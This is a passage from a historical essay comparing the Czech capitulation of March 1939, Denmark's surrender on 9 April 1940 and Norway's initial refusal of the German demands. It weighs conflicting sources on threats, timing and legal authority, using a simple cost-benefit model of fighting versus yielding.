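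It is hard to say how a war in 1938 would have gone. Hitler later told Hácha that Germany would have utterly destroyed the Czech people and that nobody could have stopped it. In a speech of 17 March 1939, printed in ibiblio's *Documents concerning German-Polish Relations and the Outbreak of Hostilities*, Chamberlain argued that nothing Britain, France or Russia could have done would have saved Czechoslovakia from invasion. Neither man was a neutral judge, since Hitler was trying to frighten Hácha and Chamberlain was defending Munich. Even if Czechoslovakia had lost, Germany would have suffered a good deal more from a war in 1938 than from one in 1939.

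In terms of the earlier comparison, Beneš had some chance (p) of preserving independence by fighting, and he gave it up for a promise that his country could keep most of its land. Hácha had almost no such chance. He also had good reason to think German promises were worthless, but in the worked example such distrust is not enough reason to fight a hopeless war.

### The night of 14–15 March

The Czech government had some warning. František Moravec, the head of military intelligence, learned from an agent in the German secret service that Germany would occupy the country on 15 March. The foreign minister, František Chvalkovský, told the cabinet that such reports were forgeries meant to cause panic and provoke Germany. According to Macmillan's *Prague in Danger*, Moravec packed part of his archive and flew out with his officers. They landed in London at about the time Hácha's train reached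 Berlin.

Hácha had asked to see Hitler, apparently at the suggestion of the German legation in Prague. Before he left, the cabinet ordered the army to stop all preparations against an occupation, in case they spoiled the talks or provoked an attack. His train waited from 4 p.m. for German permission to leave and arrived just before midnight. By then German troops had crossed the border in the north-east and taken the industrial city of Ostrava.

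Hitler received Hácha and Chvalkovský at 1.15 a.m. Göring, the foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop and General Wilhelm Keitel were also in the room. The German minutes, signed by the diplomat Walther Hewel, are the fullest account of the conversation and survive as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*.

Hácha began by flattering Hitler. He said he had long wanted to meet the man whose ideas he had read, that he had hardly known Beneš, and that he had wondered whether independence was good for Czechoslovakia. He also said he was not upset about Slovakia. He then raised his main concern, saying that the Czechs had a right to a national life of their own.

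Hitler replied with a long list of complaints about the Czech press, the dismissal of Germans and the size of the army. He had already ordered his troops to march in and to incorporate the country into Germany. They would cross the border at every point at six that morning, and the air force would occupy the airfields.

He then said that if the troops could enter peacefully, he would give the Czechs autonomy, "a certain amount of national freedom" and more of a life of their own than they had ever had under Austria. If there was a battle, he said, the Czech army would cease to exist within two days. Some Germans would die too, and the resulting hatred would force him to refuse autonomy. He said he was almost ashamed to say that he was sending a division against every Czech battalion. He advised Hácha to withdraw with Chvalkovský and discuss what to do.

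Hácha said the situation was completely clear to him and that resistance would be foolish. But he asked how he could hold back the entire Czech nation within four hours. Hitler told him to appeal to the authorities in Prague, since nobody could stop the military machine now. Hácha asked whether the only purpose was to disarm the Czech army, which might be done in some other way. Hitler answered that his decision was irrevocable. Hácha said he believed people would understand his own decision in a few years and would probably think it fortunate in fifty.

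The two Czechs then met with Göring and Ribbentrop. During the night Hácha, who was 66 and in poor health, collapsed, and a German doctor revived him. The blog Teaching the Holocaust (2018) identifies the doctor as Hitler's own physician, Theodor Morell, and says he gave Hácha an injection.

Hácha signed at about 3.55 a.m. and also spoke by telephone to General Jan Syrový, the defence minister in Prague. From 3.55, according to Jalůvka, Czech radio repeated an order in the president's name. German troops would begin occupying the country at six, nobody was to resist them, and commanders were to wait for the Germans to arrive and disarm their men. No aircraft were to take off. The reason given was that even the smallest incident would have incalculable consequences and that the Germans would respond with full brutality.

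### The session without minutes

Hewel's minutes contain no threat to bomb Prague. This absence proves little, because Hewel covered the session with Göring and Ribbentrop in half a sentence, recording only that the two sides settled the wording of an agreement. The American prosecutor who presented the minutes at the Nuremberg trial also warned the judges to read them as a biased German account, according to the transcript on PHDN, a French history site.

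The best evidence for the threat is Göring's own testimony of 14 March 1946, which LSU (Louisiana State University) reproduces. He said he had told Hácha that he would be sorry if he had to bomb beautiful Prague. He insisted that he had never intended to do it, that nobody had given such an order, and that troops could break any resistance more easily without bombing. He said he had only thought the remark might "accelerate the whole matter". Göring was on trial for planning wars of aggression, so he had an obvious reason to deny the intention but no reason to invent the remark.

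Hácha also left an account, part of which an editor quotes in German on Wikipedia's discussion page *Talk:Emil Hácha*. In it, Göring says he would be terribly sorry to destroy such a beautiful city, but would have to do it to show the English and French what his air force could achieve. Another editor objects that the quotation comes from a book published in Communist Czechoslovakia, which had its own reasons to distort these events. The quotation is weak evidence, but the words about the beautiful city match Göring's testimony. If the rest is accurate, it made the threat easier to believe, because bombing Prague would have had little military purpose against so weak an army but could have served as a warning to stronger countries.

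The sources agree much less about when Göring made the threat. In May 1939 the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, suggested to Göring that Hácha could hardly have acted of his own free will. According to Henderson's dispatch, which the prosecutor read out in court and PHDN reproduces, Göring replied that Hácha had been ready to sign everything from the start but said the constitution required him to consult Prague first. After some trouble with the telephone line, the Czech government agreed, but said it could not guarantee that no Czech battalion would fire on the Germans. Göring claimed that it was only then that he warned he would bomb Prague if any Germans died.

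| Account | Threat to Prague | Telephone call | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German minutes, March 1939 | None | Hitler tells Hácha to contact Prague | No time given |
| Göring to Henderson, May 1939 | After Prague had agreed | Before the threat | No time given |
| Prosecutor at Nuremberg, December 1945 | After Hácha had needed a doctor | Not mentioned | 4.30 a.m. |
| Göring at Nuremberg, March 1946 | While he urged Hácha to hold back the troops | After the threat | No time given |
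| Jalůvka | Before the signature | After the signature | 3.35 a.m. |
| Radio Prague International | Before the collapse | Not mentioned | 3.55 a.m. |

Göring's two versions contradict each other about the telephone call. In the first, he was answering the charge that he had forced Hácha to sign, so it suited him to place the threat as late as possible. The prosecutor's account came from British and French diplomatic documents, and none of the diplomats who wrote them was in the room.

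### What the threat added

According to the minutes, Hácha had already called resistance foolish before the session with Göring. Hewel may have made Hácha sound more willing than he was, but two details support this order of events. Hácha spoke of having four hours, which fits a conversation that ended at 2.15 with an invasion due at six. His own cabinet had also stopped the army's preparations the previous afternoon, so he can hardly have come to Berlin intending to fight.

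If the minutes are right on this point, Hácha gave up armed resistance because he believed it would fail, which makes this a case of denial. Hitler had also threatened to withhold autonomy, which is a form of punishment, but he had not mentioned bombing civilians. The comparison from the previous section gives the same result. With p at zero and a promise that is sure to be broken, the illustrative values make fighting worth −10 and yielding worth 10. If the bombing of Prague doubled the cost of war from 30 to 60, fighting would be worth −40, and the advantage of yielding would grow from 20 points to 50. The threat would therefore have changed the decision only for a leader who valued having fought at 20 to 50 points more than the 10 already in the example. Nothing in the minutes suggests that Hácha valued it that highly.

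Hácha gave up the fight before he agreed to sign away the state. When he left Hitler's study, he was still asking whether the Germans could disarm his army without an invasion. He signed about an hour and 40 minutes later. Poor telephone connections may account for some of the delay, but Radio Prague International reports that he at first refused to sign. The threat probably mattered most at this stage, because it may have secured his signature before German troops crossed the border, giving Germany a document it could show to the world.

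The threat to destroy Prague may also have helped keep the Czech army from fighting. Hácha worried that he could not restrain everyone in time, and in Göring's first version the threat was a response to that problem. The radio order passed the warning of German brutality on to every Czech commander, so an officer willing to risk his own life now had to consider what might happen to other people if he opened fire.

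Bad weather might have prevented Göring from carrying out the threat that morning. It forced the Germans to cancel their planned airborne landings, kept the first German aircraft from reaching Czech airfields until the afternoon, and would probably have hampered bombers too. But Hácha could not count on that, and a day's delay would not have saved the city. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, so Göring's claim at his trial that the threat was empty is not enough reason to dismiss it.

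Jalůvka mentions an estimate by modern military experts that resistance would have led to about a million Czechoslovak deaths. He does not explain how they reached it, and it seems far too high for a campaign that Hitler expected to finish in two days. The figure might make sense if it covers the whole occupation, including years of reprisals, and not only the fighting.

The wish to spare Prague soon became the accepted explanation for the capitulation. On 20 March the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the House of Lords that the Czech representatives had probably capitulated to save their people from a swift and destructive bombardment. The writer Milada Součková noted in her diary, part of which appears in Muzeum literatury's *Typescript of the book "Testimony. Diary from 1939"*, that many people did not blame Hácha for not letting Prague be bombed. She suspected that some of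 them did not ask their neighbours for heroism because they did not want it asked of themselves.

### Whether Hácha could sign

Hácha was old, ill and in a foreign capital in the middle of the night when he made the decision, with a deadline a few hours away. The only other Czech at the meeting with Hitler, Chvalkovský, had spent the previous months urging cooperation with Germany. Hitler told Hácha that he had lost confidence in the Czech government but believed that Hácha and Chvalkovský were sincere, which invited the two men to act without their colleagues.

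If the cabinet had met in Prague to decide, it would probably not have ordered the army to fight, given what the ministers had done that afternoon. But it might well have refused to sign. It could have told the troops not to resist and protested against the invasion, as the Danish government did a year later. Isolating Hácha probably did more to secure his signature than to change the military outcome.

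As president and commander-in-chief, Hácha could order the army not to resist, but his authority to hand over the country was less clear. Jalůvka says that the signature violated the constitution and that Hácha had no chance to consult the rest of the cabinet or the army leadership, let alone parliament. In his account, the Germans let Hácha speak to Prague only after he had signed, and then only to pass on the orders. Göring, however, told Henderson that the cabinet had agreed beforehand. If radio stations were broadcasting the order by 3.55 and Hácha signed then, he must have spoken to Prague before signing. But the people in Prague may have agreed only to hold back the army, and even Göring did not claim that parliament had a say.

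The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Agreement between Hitler and Dr. Hacha (president of Czechoslovakia)* is a single paragraph. According to the text, Hácha and Chvalkovský had come to Berlin "at their own request", and Hácha, to secure peace in the region, "confidently placed the fate of the Czech people" and their country in Hitler's hands. Hitler accepted and promised the Czechs an autonomous national life under German protection. The declaration does not mention troops, borders or parliamentary approval, and it does not define autonomy or give the Czechs any way to enforce it.

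On 16 March Hitler issued a decree that made Bohemia and Moravia part of Germany, with a German "Protector" who could veto their laws. *Od obrany národních zájmů k oportunismu* (Kokoška, 2025) points out that by that summer the Germans had made clear that they did not intend to respect even formal autonomy.

Britain told Germany that the changes had no legal basis, and France refused to recognise them. President Hácha had no authority to give up the country's independence, which later helped Beneš argue that Czechoslovakia still existed. This made no difference on 15 March, because the army obeyed Hácha without questioning his authority.

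### The Czajánek barracks

One garrison fought because the Germans arrived before the order not to resist. On the evening of 14 March, a German column drove into the town of Místek, south of Ostrava, where part of a Czech infantry regiment was housed in the Czajánek barracks, a former factory. According to Skýpala's *Plukovník in memoriam Karel Pavlík* (2000), most of the men had been in the army for only two weeks. Several officers were there for a Polish lesson.

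When the sentries recognised the Germans, shooting broke out. Captain Karel Pavlík, who had come to watch the class, took over the defence and fired a machine gun himself. The Germans lit the building with searchlights and used an anti-aircraft gun and an armoured car. The Czechs had rifles and light machine guns but very little ammunition. When it began to run out, the battalion commander ordered a ceasefire and sent out a lieutenant with a white flag. The Germans seized him, and the garrison surrendered.

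Skýpala counts two lightly wounded Czechs. Jalůvka counts six, and says that the Germans broke off the attack to preserve the appearance of a peaceful occupation, while the Czechs stopped firing only the next morning after repeated orders. Skýpala's account of a shorter fight fits better with the minutes of Hitler's meeting with Hácha, because Hitler told Hácha that night that German troops had already crushed resistance at one barracks. Germany published no casualty figures. *Life Story of One from the Last Defenders of Czajánek Barracks* (2011) estimates 12 to 18 German dead, while Fandom's *Battle of Czajánek's barracks* gives 6 to 18.

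Pavlík was an unlikely hero. He had finished 88th of 105 at the military academy, and a superior had once called him superficial and careless. He later joined the underground, and the Germans executed him at the Mauthausen concentration camp in January 1943.

Hardly anyone followed his example once the president's order had gone out on the radio. Lieutenant-Colonel Josef Mašin wanted to resist with his regiment and began destroying its equipment, but the army suspended him overnight and charged him with mutiny. Most officers waited in their barracks. German troops crossed the border at six, reached the edge of Prague at 8.35 and held the castle by eleven. Hitler arrived at the castle that evening.

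Further east, Czechoslovak troops were still fighting. Hungary had invaded Ruthenia on 14 March, and the division stationed there held out for several days before retreating into Slovakia and Romania. It had 16 men killed and 86 wounded, while Hungary admitted to 72 dead. The division was short of reinforcements and losing men to desertion, but it could inflict losses on the Hungarians and had no order to let them through.

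## The belief that fighting was useless: Denmark, April 1940

Denmark stopped fighting within two hours of hearing the German demands because its ministers thought that more fighting would achieve nothing. This motive differs from fear of punishment, since a government that thinks its position is hopeless would stop even if the enemy had promised to spare every civilian. In the earlier comparison, hopelessness means that p is close to zero, while a threat of punishment raises C.

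In Denmark, the belief that defence was hopeless came long before the German threat and had shaped the army that met the Germans on 9 April.

### An army to guard neutrality

Thorvald Stauning, a Social Democrat, governed in coalition with the Social Liberals, whose leading figure, Peter Munch, was foreign minister. Munch had been defence minister during the First World War, when Denmark stayed neutral, and he hoped to keep it neutral again. His policy required forces that could patrol Danish waters and airspace and show both sides that neither could use the country against the other, but it did not require an army that could win a battle.

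Alsing Andersen, the defence minister in 1940, defended this policy in a February 1955 debate printed in the Danish parliamentary record, Folketingstidende (1955). He explained that the navy had spread its ships around the Great Belt, the northern tip of Jutland and the west coast, where foreign warships were most likely to violate Danish neutrality. Nobody in authority thought Copenhagen was in particular danger, so few ships guarded it. About 300 gendarmes watched the land border. They had rifles, but their orders were to report an invasion and fall back to join the army.

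In the spring of 1939 Munch turned down a Swedish offer of military agreements and signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. When war came, the government called up some extra men but soon released them. By April 1940 the army was down to 14,000 or 15,000 men, according to Pontoppidan's *Kong Christian under Besættelsen*, a book about King Christian X's life under the occupation. Andersen said that the ministry had refused the generals' repeated requests for large call-ups and defences near the border, because conspicuous military activity might make Germany suspicious. He could not remember any political party asking for more troops that winter. Poland had collapsed in weeks, little had happened since, and most people saw little point in keeping large numbers of men in uniform.

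Parliament's resolution on defence of 19 January 1940 limited the government's freedom to decide in advance that Denmark would not fight. Even the Social Democrats' spokesman in the 1955 debate accepted that the resolution ruled out such a decision.

### The warnings from Berlin

The Danish legation in Berlin had been sending home rumours of German plans since January, but Munch did not see the early reports. On 1 April the naval attaché, Kjølsen, brought him a letter about troops and ships gathering on the Baltic coast. Munch was not alarmed, because the letter did not name Denmark.

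The warning of 4 April was much more specific. The Swedish naval attaché and the Dutch military attaché told the legation that Germany would attack Denmark the following week. The Parlamentariske Kommission's *Beretning til Folketinget* (1946), a report by the second parliamentary inquiry into the invasion, traces this information to officers around Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. A Danish journalist told the inquiry that the officers had leaked the plan in the hope that British warships would appear off Norway and force Hitler to call off the operation. The Danish minister in Berlin, Herluf Zahle, thought the news so important that he sent a secretary by air to deliver it to Munch at home that evening.

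Munch had reasons to doubt the report. He found it hard to believe that officers of the German high command would commit such obvious treason. The report also gave an unconvincing motive, that Germany wanted submarine and air bases on the west coast of Jutland, though that coast was poorly suited to them. It put the attack on southern Norway last, after the Netherlands and perhaps Belgium. The Dutch attaché had a good record, but one of his best warnings had looked like a false alarm. He had predicted an attack on the Netherlands for 11 November 1939, and Germany had cancelled it two hours before it was due to begin.

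Even so, Munch went to see Stauning and the king that same evening and suggested recalling soldiers who had recently gone home with their uniforms. The cabinet wanted better evidence first. On 5 April his ministry asked what Norway and Sweden made of similar reports. Norway attached no importance to them, and Sweden thought them greatly exaggerated. According to the Parlamentariske Kommission's *Beretninger til Folketinget* (1951), the head of the Danish foreign ministry remembered the Norwegian envoy adding privately that his government was surprised an experienced diplomat could believe such things. The Norwegians later denied this. Zahle then softened his warning and wondered whether the leak was a German trick. On 6 April the cabinet decided to wait, and did not meet again until the 8th.

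Svensson's *Fuld Besked om 9. April* (1946), a journalist's digest of the first inquiry's 700-page report, sets out the thinking behind this delay. Germany seemed to have no reason to attack Denmark for its own sake, though it might well attack Norway. The Germans might leave Denmark alone if they were certain it would stay quiet behind them, but they would occupy it to protect their supply lines if they saw it mobilising. Denmark therefore had to do nothing until it was certain of an attack, which was possible only once the attack had begun.

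No warning could refute this argument, because German troops near the border might be about to invade or might be there only in case Denmark did something rash. In the second case, the right response was still to do nothing. Svensson wrote that the government staked everything on one card. It accepted this risk more easily because it thought the army could not stop a German offensive even at full strength.

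The bet also depended on judging Germany's aims correctly. *Truslen mod Danmark* (Helstrup, 2000), a study of how Danish leaders saw the threat, distinguishes between an attack by a power that doubts Denmark's neutrality and one by a power that needs Danish territory to reach somewhere else. Careful behaviour might prevent the first kind of attack but not the second, which was the kind Germany had planned. Historians broadly agree, Helstrup notes, that Danish leaders expected something serious that might involve their country, but not for this reason or on this scale.

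### Monday 8 April

By the morning of 8 April the evidence was hard to miss. A German squadron had sailed north through the Great Belt, troopships lay in Baltic ports, and a column was moving towards the border. Pontoppidan says the column had 2,400 vehicles and halted about a kilometre and a half south of Denmark. A military intelligence officer had been reporting these movements since 3 April, and contacted the general staff eight to ten times a day after the 5th. Yet on 7 April, according to Munch's notes, Andersen made inquiries and reported that everything seemed quiet.

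The army command asked to move troops forward in southern Jutland, but Andersen advised the cabinet against it. He told the party leaders that evening that concentrating troops and moving them towards the border could look like a dangerous provocation and give Hitler an excuse. At the same meeting, hours before the invasion, the politicians were still worrying about violations of neutrality and discussed moving anti-aircraft guns to the west coast to deal with foreign planes that strayed over the island of Rømø.

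Pontoppidan's summary of the day's decisions, that nothing was to be done so as not to provoke the Germans, is slightly too strong. Andersen maintained that he had told the service chiefs to put the navy on alert. This did not happen, and he and Vice-Admiral Hjalmar Rechnitzer, the head of the navy, later disagreed about why.

In 1955 Andersen defended these decisions with two arguments that are hard to reconcile. He said that mobilising might have provoked an attack, and also that Germany had planned the invasion in every detail and would have carried it out whatever Denmark did. If the second claim is true, mobilising could not have provoked the invasion. The fear of provoking Germany can still excuse the ministers for misjudging its intentions, because they did not know on 8 April what they knew in 1955, but it does not show that not mobilising did any good.

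### The German memorandum

The German minister in Copenhagen, Cecil von Renthe-Fink, called on Munch before dawn on 9 April. The Danish government's account, quoted in the Nuremberg transcript on PHDN, begins the day's events at 4.20 a.m. The History Man at Large (2020), a history blog, says the meeting ended at 4.35, after which Munch telephoned the king and Stauning to tell them what the German note said. German troops were already crossing the border.

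Germany presented the same case in Copenhagen and Oslo. The version for Norway survives in English as the German government's *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940). It has four main parts:

1. Britain and France were about to seize places in Scandinavia, and Germany claimed to have conclusive evidence of this.
2. The Scandinavian states lacked the will or the strength to stop them, so Germany would take over their "protection" for the rest of the war.
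3. German troops did not come as enemies. Germany had no intention of infringing the country's territorial integrity or political independence "now or in the future".
4. German forces would break any resistance "by all possible means", and it would lead only to "absolutely useless bloodshed".

The fourth point is a threat of denial, a warning to a government that its soldiers will die without affecting the result. Unlike Göring's threat to Prague, it does not mention bombing a city or harming civilians. The Danish ministers already believed that fighting would not change the result, so Germany did not have to persuade them. The Norwegian ministers received the same argument that morning and rejected it.

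The third point gave Denmark a reason to hope that yielding would preserve something. Olesen (2014), in *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945*, interprets it as a promise that the Danish political system would continue and that Germany would not demand southern Jutland, where it had never recognised the border of 1920. The Danes could not know that Germany would give Luxembourg almost the same assurance a month later and break it within ten weeks, but they did know what had happened to the Czechs, and that Germany was now breaking a non-aggression pact it had signed with Denmark less than a year earlier.

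German aircraft dropped leaflets with a similar message for ordinary Danes. The text, which Olesen reproduces, is in clumsy Danish mixed with Norwegian. According to the leaflet, German forces had taken the most important military sites, the German and Danish governments were working out an agreement to preserve the kingdom, its army and its freedom, and resistance would be useless. When the first copies fell, the Danish government had not yet agreed to anything.

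### The palace meeting

In Copenhagen harbour, a German troopship sailed past the Middelgrund fort, which did not fire. The fort's warning gun did not work, and the second inquiry could not rule out sabotage. The ship tied up at the Langelinie quay. According to an account reproduced by PHDN, about 800 soldiers landed, blew open the gate of the old citadel, captured its surprised garrison and sent a detachment to Amalienborg, the royal palace. The Royal Guard fought them in the square while the king and his ministers were deciding what to do.

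Axel Pontoppidan gives a detailed account of the discussion. He had served under Christian in the Royal Guard, visited him often during the war, and wrote his book in 1945 on the initiative of one of the king's sons. He clearly admired the king. He reports, for instance, that on 6 April Christian suggested an alarm exercise for Tuesday the 9th, and takes this as a sign of near-prophetic ability.

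At 5.45, having just received Stauning and Munch, the king called in General William Prior, the commander of the army, and Rechnitzer. The crown prince was there, and the queen came in a little later, looking pale. The king's first words were "Can we fight?" Prior replied that he was sure there was already fighting at the border. The king asked the others whether they should not go on for another quarter of an hour.

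Andersen and Rechnitzer proposed stopping the fighting at once. Andersen added that, as things stood, he would take responsibility for that decision without hesitation. Prior wanted the king to go with him to the army camp at Høvelte, north of the city, and fight to the last. The king refused to leave Copenhagen and said that his place was with his government. Prior said that the government could come too, but the king refused again.

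Christian then asked whether a short fight would change how other countries saw Denmark. Munch, who had been silent until then, said a few minutes more would hardly matter. The crown prince thought they should stop immediately. At six o'clock the king suddenly made up his mind and gave the order. Someone asked Prior to stop the shooting in the square, but he said he could not bring himself to do it, so the king's adjutant went instead.

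Pontoppidan attributes no words to Stauning, although he was prime minister and countersigned the proclamation that followed. Stauning may have said what he wanted before the officers came in. In his speech to parliament that day, *Thorvald Staunings meddelelse om den tyske hærs indmarch i Danmark* (Stauning, 1940), he said the decision was made between 5 and 5.30, and Andersen recalled driving to the palace at about five. If these times are right, the politicians may have largely settled the matter before Prior could make his case.

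The parliamentary record supports Pontoppidan's account that Andersen and Rechnitzer wanted to stop fighting at once. Just before they left for the palace, Rechnitzer had put the navy on alert but told it not to fire without further orders. Andersen let this stand and allowed no new orders until the meeting was over. He said in 1955 that he had not wanted fighting in the harbour, so close to the palace, to make the discussion impossible. He also said that ships at the landing places were still meant to defend themselves under their standing instructions. Both men had therefore already acted to limit the fighting. A royal order of 1952 made it illegal to wait for instructions in this way.

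The guards fought for about half an hour, and King Christian, watching from a palace window, saw one of them fall. The sources disagree about whether any guard died. PHDN reports three guards wounded, one fatally. Pontoppidan also counts three wounded, but says the king later gave each of them a silver cup, which suggests that all three survived.

### The bombers overhead

Fear of punishment was also a factor. German bombers circled low over Copenhagen during the meeting, dropping leaflets, and everyone could see that they might have dropped bombs instead. Stauning told parliament that he and the king had made their decision knowing that bombers were over the capital, and that they had wanted to spare the country the consequences of war.

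It is less clear whether Germany explicitly threatened to bomb the cities. The Evening Post's *Invasion of Denmark* (1940), a New Zealand report taken from London's Daily Telegraph, describes a one-hour ultimatum backed by such a threat. But it also claims that the Danish government had unanimously decided to resist and the king, Stauning and Munch overruled it. That contradicts everything Andersen said about his own position, so the report is poor evidence for the rest of the story.

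The bombers probably mattered less than the belief that defence was hopeless. The government had refused to mobilise the day before, when no bombers were over the city, and the navy already had orders to hold its fire before the meeting began. Without the aircraft the king might have got his extra quarter of an hour, but it is hard to imagine Andersen or Munch agreeing to go to Høvelte.

### "Under protest"

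Munch drafted the answer to Germany. In it, the government said it had decided "under protest" to arrange the country's affairs with regard to the occupation that had taken place. The king and Stauning used the same words in a proclamation telling the population not to resist, to keep calm and to behave loyally towards everyone in authority.

The government was careful to accept the occupation as a fact without saying that Germany had any right to it. Unlike Hácha, the Danes signed nothing that handed their country over, so they could still claim to be sovereign and neutral and hold Germany to its promise. But the order to stop shooting mattered most to the German army, and it came within minutes.

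The speed of the capitulation soon led to rumours that the government had arranged it beforehand. One version had Munch meeting Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, near Rostock on 17 March. The Parlamentariske Kommission investigated and concluded that no such meeting took place. Bøgholm, a critic of Munch who had gone through the German documents, agreed. He pointed out that German preparations did not change in mid-March, as they surely would have if the Danes had promised not to fight, and that in April Himmler did not know who held the main political posts in Copenhagen.

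### Was fighting useless?

The government's case can be written as a short argument:

1. Denmark cannot hold out against Germany.
2. Nobody will come to help.
3. Fighting will therefore change nothing.
4. So the fighting should stop.

On the morning of 9 April the first premise was plainly true. The Germans were in the capital, the fleet was elsewhere and the army was tiny. Critics usually object that the government had made it true. In 1955 members of the Liberal party argued that parliament's January resolution had required a force able to resist a surprise attack. Two Conservatives, Poul Møller and Tesdorpf, thought the forces should at least have been strong enough to keep the government from having to decide as "prisoners of war".

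Andersen replied that no army Denmark could have raised would have prevented the invasion, even with the few extra regiments the Liberals had wanted in 1937. A stronger force might have fought for a day or perhaps two, and he asked how many Danes his critics would have sacrificed for that. He thought defeat would have made Denmark a conquered country rather than an occupied one, and that the Germans would have treated it from the start as harshly as they treated others. In terms of the earlier comparison, he was claiming that d, the share of what it valued that Denmark would keep after defeat, was very small.

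This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Denmark could have saved itself, but a weaker one to the two Conservatives, who were asking for time to make a free decision. Given a day, the government could have left the capital, consulted parliament or appealed to other countries. Andersen asked where it was supposed to go, a fair question when Norway was also under attack. But the ministers' lack of a plan was at least as serious as their lack of troops. Luxembourg had a far smaller army, and its ministers still escaped a month later because they had decided in January to leave and had made preparations.

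The evidence for the second premise is strong. When Stauning visited London in 1937, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, said he was glad Denmark was not asking for promises, because Britain could not have given any. In January 1940 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, told Scandinavian journalists that Norway and Sweden at least had a ditch between them and the tiger. He said Denmark was so close to Germany that help was impossible, and he would not guarantee the country. Denmark had to "balance", a word that Andersen quoted with satisfaction.

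Bøgholm replied that Churchill was describing the result of Danish policy. Munch had rejected the Swedish offer of military agreements, and he and Stauning had ignored British warnings for years, so naturally nobody was preparing to help. This is partly right, but the Swedish offer was probably worth less than Bøgholm implied. Sweden refused to send its army to Finland during the Winter War, and Denmark would have been harder to defend than Finland.

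The conclusion that "fighting will change nothing" is less secure than these premises. Fighting could not have kept Denmark independent, but it might have affected the invasion of Norway, which Germany wanted Danish airfields to support. In the first years after 9 April, some Danes argued that a mobilised Denmark could have upset that plan. Andersen called this pure fantasy. He was right that Denmark could not have stopped the invasion, since German troops were landing in Norway the same morning, but a day or two of fighting in Jutland might have delayed their air support. It is difficult to say how much this would have mattered, and there is no sign that anyone at the palace considered it.

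The king did consider foreign opinion. Munch's answer was true of a few more minutes of fighting, which would not have impressed anyone. But Prior had just proposed a much longer fight, and Munch did not say whether that would have made a difference.

The third premise alone does not establish the conclusion, because fighting can be worthwhile even when it cannot bring victory. If p is zero in the earlier example, fighting is better than yielding when R, the value of having fought, exceeds the losses from the war by more than 40q. If the German promise is worthless, R only has to exceed the losses. If Germany is 80 per cent likely to keep its word, R has to exceed them by more than 32 points. The case for stopping therefore rested partly on trust in Germany, as Stauning acknowledged when he told parliament that he and the king had relied on its assurance.

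The same reasoning applies to the king's quarter of an hour. Suppose it would have lost Denmark 1 point and gained it 3 in self-respect and foreign goodwill. It would then have been worthwhile unless it lowered q, the probability that Germany would keep its promise. A fall from 0.8 to 0.75 would have cancelled the gain.

Prior seems to have put a much higher value on resistance, since he wanted to continue a fight that he can't have expected to win. Bøgholm thought Munch's first priority was to avoid fighting, whatever happened. That may be too simple, because Munch suggested recalling soldiers on 4 April, while his colleagues wanted to wait. Bøgholm believed that Munch had acted on a deep conviction about what was best for Denmark, and did not accuse him of cowardice or bad faith. He also admitted that most Danes had supported the policy until the invasion. Folketingstidende records that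 in February 1955 a parliamentary committee unanimously advised against impeaching anyone.

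## Time to decide and the power to surrender: Norway, April 1940

On the morning of 9 April 1940, Norway's cabinet received the same German memorandum as Denmark's and rejected it within about an hour. But by the next afternoon, Norway's foreign minister was asking whether Germany would accept a different, friendlier Norwegian government. Norway fought on, but for a day and a half it was unclear whether it would.

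The Norwegian leaders had time and space to reconsider, which the Danish leaders in their palace did not. They had also moved out of German reach. This mattered because Germany needed more than the capital to obtain a surrender. It needed someone with lawful authority to order the army to stop fighting and to appoint ministers who would cooperate, and nobody left in Oslo could do either.

| Time | Event |
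|---|---|
| 9 April, about midnight | German warships enter the Oslofjord |
| 5 a.m. | The German minister, Curt Bräuer, presents the demands; the cabinet refuses |
| 6.22 a.m. | The cruiser *Blücher* sinks |
| 7.23 a.m. | King, cabinet and about 100 members of parliament leave Oslo by train |
| About 1 p.m. | Parliament meets at Hamar |
| 6.30 p.m. | Parliament meets again and decides to negotiate |
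| 7.30 p.m. | Vidkun Quisling declares himself prime minister on the radio |
| 9.40 p.m. | Parliament meets at Elverum, names negotiators and hands its powers to the cabinet |
| 10 April, about 2 a.m. | Norwegian troops stop a German column at Midtskogen |
| Afternoon | The king meets Bräuer at Elverum |
| About 8 p.m. | Bräuer receives the refusal by telephone |
| 11 April, 5.30 p.m. | German aircraft bomb Nybergsund, where the cabinet has been meeting |

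### A surprised cabinet

The Norwegian ministers had prepared no better than the Danes. *Norges tragik 1940* ("Norway's tragedy 1940"), a 1946 article in the Swedish journal Svensk Tidskrift, summarises the findings of Norway's official commission of inquiry. On 4 April the Dutch military attaché in Berlin told a Norwegian diplomat named Stang that Germany planned to attack Norway on the 9th. The Norwegian legation's report that day did not mention the warning, and the commission wondered whether Stang had withheld it out of sympathy for Germany or out of "boundless indifference". Warnings naming Norway arrived from the 5th, but the foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, did not share them with his colleagues.

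On 8 April Britain and France mined Norwegian waters, and politicians in Oslo spent the day discussing the minelaying. According to *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, a history published by the Norwegian parliament, nobody in the debate raised mobilisation. Late that evening the cabinet ordered the navy to lay mines in the Oslofjord, but the German ships had passed before the order arrived. During the night the cabinet decided to mobilise the army. The ministers believed they had ordered a general call-up, but a commission later found that the order was for a partial, secret one, with the first men to report on the 11th. Southern Norway had about 7,000 soldiers on its training grounds and none guarding the coast.

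Bräuer came to see Koht at 5 a.m. The Norwegian government described the conversation in a White Paper of 14 April, which is reported in English in *White Paper Issued*, a New Zealand newspaper article on Papers Past. When Koht said he had to consult the cabinet, Bräuer replied that the German operation had gone so far that only immediate acceptance could stop it. The cabinet quickly decided that "no independent country would accept such demands". Koht gave Bräuer the answer and reminded him of Hitler's recent remark that a people who submitted to an aggressor without any resistance did not deserve to exist.

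Elverum Folk High School's *History*, a local account by the school where parliament met that night, adds that the Norwegians refused even though someone pointed out that Denmark had already agreed. This is doubtful, because the Danish king gave his order at about six, and Norway's answer was probably ready by then.

The Norwegian cabinet can't have refused Germany's demands because it trusted its army, which it had only just begun to call up. Its forts had been exchanging fire with German ships for hours, so the ministers were deciding whether to stop a fight that had already begun. The Danish government had more reason to stop, because the shooting in Copenhagen was outside the palace windows, while the fighting near Oslo was still some way down the fjord.

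### The *Blücher*

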